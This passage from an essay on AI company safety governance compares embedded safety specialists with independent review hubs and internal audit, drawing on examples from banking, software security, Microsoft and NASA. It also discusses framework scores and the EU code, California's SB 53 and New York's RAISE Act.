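Cases like these come from investigations of failures, so they offer little evidence about banks where the arrangement worked. In a fairer comparison from 2013, the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management before the financial crisis. They found that banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans and performed better during the crisis. This does not prove that the risk departments caused the difference, because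 cautious banks may prefer both strong risk departments and safer loans. The study is still better evidence for an independent check than anything available about AI companies.

### Security champions and hub and spoke

Software companies face a problem much more like the one at AI companies, and they usually appoint some of the ordinary engineers in each team as security champions. A central security group trains the champions, chooses the tools and handles anything difficult.

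Champions give a company access to many teams for little staff time. If 100 champions each spend a tenth of their week on security, the company gets ten full-time equivalents spread over 100 teams. But a champion can rarely stop a release, and security work is the first thing champions drop when a deadline approaches. Stopping a risky release depends on the central group, which may control an automatic test that every change has to pass. In industry surveys, champions are much more common at companies with well-developed security programmes. This is weak evidence that champions help, because such companies also do more of every other kind of security work.

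Microsoft has strengthened the link between its embedded security staff and its central security leadership. In 2024 an American government review board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China got into senior officials' email accounts. The board also called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft responded by appointing deputy security chiefs for its engineering divisions, under its chief information security officer, and by tying part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. A deputy in a product division can therefore appeal to somebody outside it, and the head of the division has a financial reason to listen. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these changes have made Microsoft's products safer.

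Microsoft organizes its responsible-AI work similarly. Its central office writes the rules and reviews especially sensitive uses, and people in the product groups apply the rules from day to day. Two months after abolishing its ethics and society team, the company published staffing figures of a kind it had not given at the time. Nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. If the other 221 or so spent a fifth of their week on it, the total was about 173 full-time equivalents, and if they spent half, about 240. The gap between these estimates is larger than the team Microsoft had abolished, but the figures at least give outsiders a basis for a rough count.

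### What AI companies promise in writing

In their December 2025 assessment of twelve AI companies, Stelling and colleagues scored each company's safety framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A practice that a framework didn't mention got 0%, partial coverage got 25%, and thorough coverage with minor gaps got 75%. A statement that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas, including governance. One researcher did the first scoring on governance, and two others reviewed all the scores.

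Most scores for independent checks were very low. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for having a board risk committee, with 90% each. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. The table covers seven of the twelve companies.

| Company | Risk committee of the board | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% |
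| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

At least one company describes each kind of check reasonably well, but no company describes all of them. A company that copied its rivals' best governance promises would score 75% for governance, while the median company scores 20%. Most of these practices already exist in banking and aviation, so a company that lacks them has probably not tried very hard to adopt them.

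High marks in SaferAI's assessment can also hide limits. Anthropic's outside reviews cover whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. OpenAI got 50% for having someone who can challenge management, because its leaders can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, did well on external audit, but SaferAI had helped write the company's framework.

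xAI shows how little a written framework can mean. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for the commitment to managing risk that its leaders expressed, and 75% for protecting whistleblowers. Six months after xAI published that framework, a former employee was describing safety there as "a dead org". The opposite mistake is possible too. Microsoft and Amazon have large audit departments and may check more than their frameworks describe.

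### An internal audit function

In the same month, Gomez and colleagues proposed how an AI company could fill the largest gap with internal auditors. These auditors report to the board, so the executives they check cannot quietly suppress their findings. They do not approve launches. They can examine the models, the systems around them such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, meaning who makes decisions and whether they follow the rules.

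The company can have its own staff or an outside firm do the auditing. Its own staff know its systems and can see secret material without sending it outside, but outsiders may accuse them of judging their own work. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, may want to sell it other services, and would need access to material that could be catastrophic if it leaked. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo moved from outside auditors to mostly its own staff between 2018 and 2024.

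Auditors also need more than organization charts and policies, from which they can confirm only that a rule exists. They have to interview staff and read incident records to find out whether people follow it, and they need technical access to check a model's safeguards. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written policies for handling security risks but had not fixed a flaw it knew about when hackers stole the data of well over 100 million people in 2017.

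An auditor with access to interviews and incident records could answer most of the questions about a dispersed team that outsiders cannot, including how often managers acted on the problems that specialists reported. The audit would not require access to a model's weights. The board would get the findings even if the company never published them.

No AI company has shown that this works, and the argument for it is by analogy with other industries. Auditors also look mostly at what has already happened, so a board might learn only after the launch that Ruth's manager had dismissed her concern.

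### Cost, delay and ignorance

Staffing an independent check leaves fewer people to embed. In the earlier example, ten specialists embedded in the ten riskiest of forty groups saw 72% of the company's problems. If the company keeps four of the ten in a hub, the other six might cover groups with 60% of the problems and see 90% of those, or 54% of the total. If managers act on a quarter of what embedded specialists tell them, the ten get 18% of all problems fixed. To match that, the six would need managers to act on a third. So the hub gets more problems fixed if being able to appeal to somebody outside the group raises the share that managers act on from a quarter to more than a third. That seems likely if the hub owns the safety requirements, but doubtful if it only gives advice.

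How long launches are delayed depends on what the independent staff have to approve. Reviewing every launch holds up good ones too, but if they rule only on waiver requests, launches that pass their tests don't have to wait. Suppose 5% of the forty groups' 480 yearly changes fail a required test. The hub would have 24 requests, and if its four people spent half their time on them, each request would get nearly four person-weeks. But this saves time only if the tests catch the serious problems, and somebody has to keep improving them.

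Audits are slow for a different reason. Gomez and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a company's controls would go through about three releases between yearly audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. More frequent audits would require safety staff to spend more time answering auditors' questions, which is not worthwhile if it leaves them less time to look for problems. Reporting lines and decision rules suit yearly audits better, but even these can change several times in one summer, as they did at OpenAI.

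Other industries give the most support to the objection that hub staff would know too little about the work they check. NASA's safety engineers were too far from mainstream engineering to influence the shuttle's design, and two decades later the agency knew too little about Starliner. A hub of people who last trained a model three years ago would have similar trouble with AI. The Navy's reactor programme deals with this by regularly sending key headquarters staff to work in the field. An AI company could do the same by having specialists spend, say, 18 months in a product group and then 18 months in the hub. They could then end up judging their own work, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before anyone audits controls they helped to design, though that may be hard to arrange in a company with ten specialists.

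The last objection is that the check may be independent only on paper, as it was at NASA before 2003 and in one unit of JPMorgan. Organization charts are a poor guide to whether a check is independent, but in both cases an investigator could have found the problem by asking who paid the checkers and what happened when somebody broke a limit. NASA's programmes paid for their own inspectors, and JPMorgan's traders kept trading after breaking limits.

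### What the law would reveal

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes furthest in setting out who inside a company is responsible for safety. It asks signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, roughly large-scale harm from the most advanced models. These are overseeing how the company manages the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for core business that may create the risk, such as research or product development.

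Under that condition, a company may still put every specialist in a product or research group, but it needs a senior person outside those groups to monitor the risk. OpenAI signed the code, and Meta declined to. Since July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety has reported to an executive who also runs research. This merger of safety and research does not by itself breach the code, because OpenAI could give the monitoring job to somebody else, but the European regulator would have good reason to ask who that person is. The code also asks companies to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Leike complained in 2024 about a lack of such resources.

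California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific. Large developers of advanced models must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to ensure they follow it, but they choose those practices themselves. If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework.

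New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 called for companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. The amended law centres on a published framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Outsiders will probably learn about as much from it as from SB 53 about who is responsible inside a company.

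None of the three requires a company to announce that it has broken up a safety team. A break-up would come to light only if it changed something the company had been required to write down. Signatories to the European code must describe how they allocate responsibility in a framework they send to the EU's AI Office, and must explain later changes. The AI Office might therefore learn that a named role had disappeared, but the public might see only a summary. In California, companies must publish the framework itself, but a company that never mentioned the team in it would have nothing to correct. This gives a careful company a reason to include less detail. For example, if OpenAI's framework assigns decisions to its leaders and its Safety Advisory Group, the company could spread the Preparedness team's work among other staff without revising the framework.

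These laws also cover only extreme harms. California's addresses events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Meta's Responsible AI team worked mainly on fairness, privacy and similar problems, so Meta could have broken it up in the same way under all three sets of rules. The rules would not cover Ruth's chatbot either.

SB 53 may help the specialists more than the public. It protects employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. Directors and officers must receive these reports at least every quarter, so a specialist in a product group can reach the board without going through her manager. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.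 If a specialist's new manager gradually fills her week with product work, the company might no longer consider such risk work part of her job by the time she has something to report.
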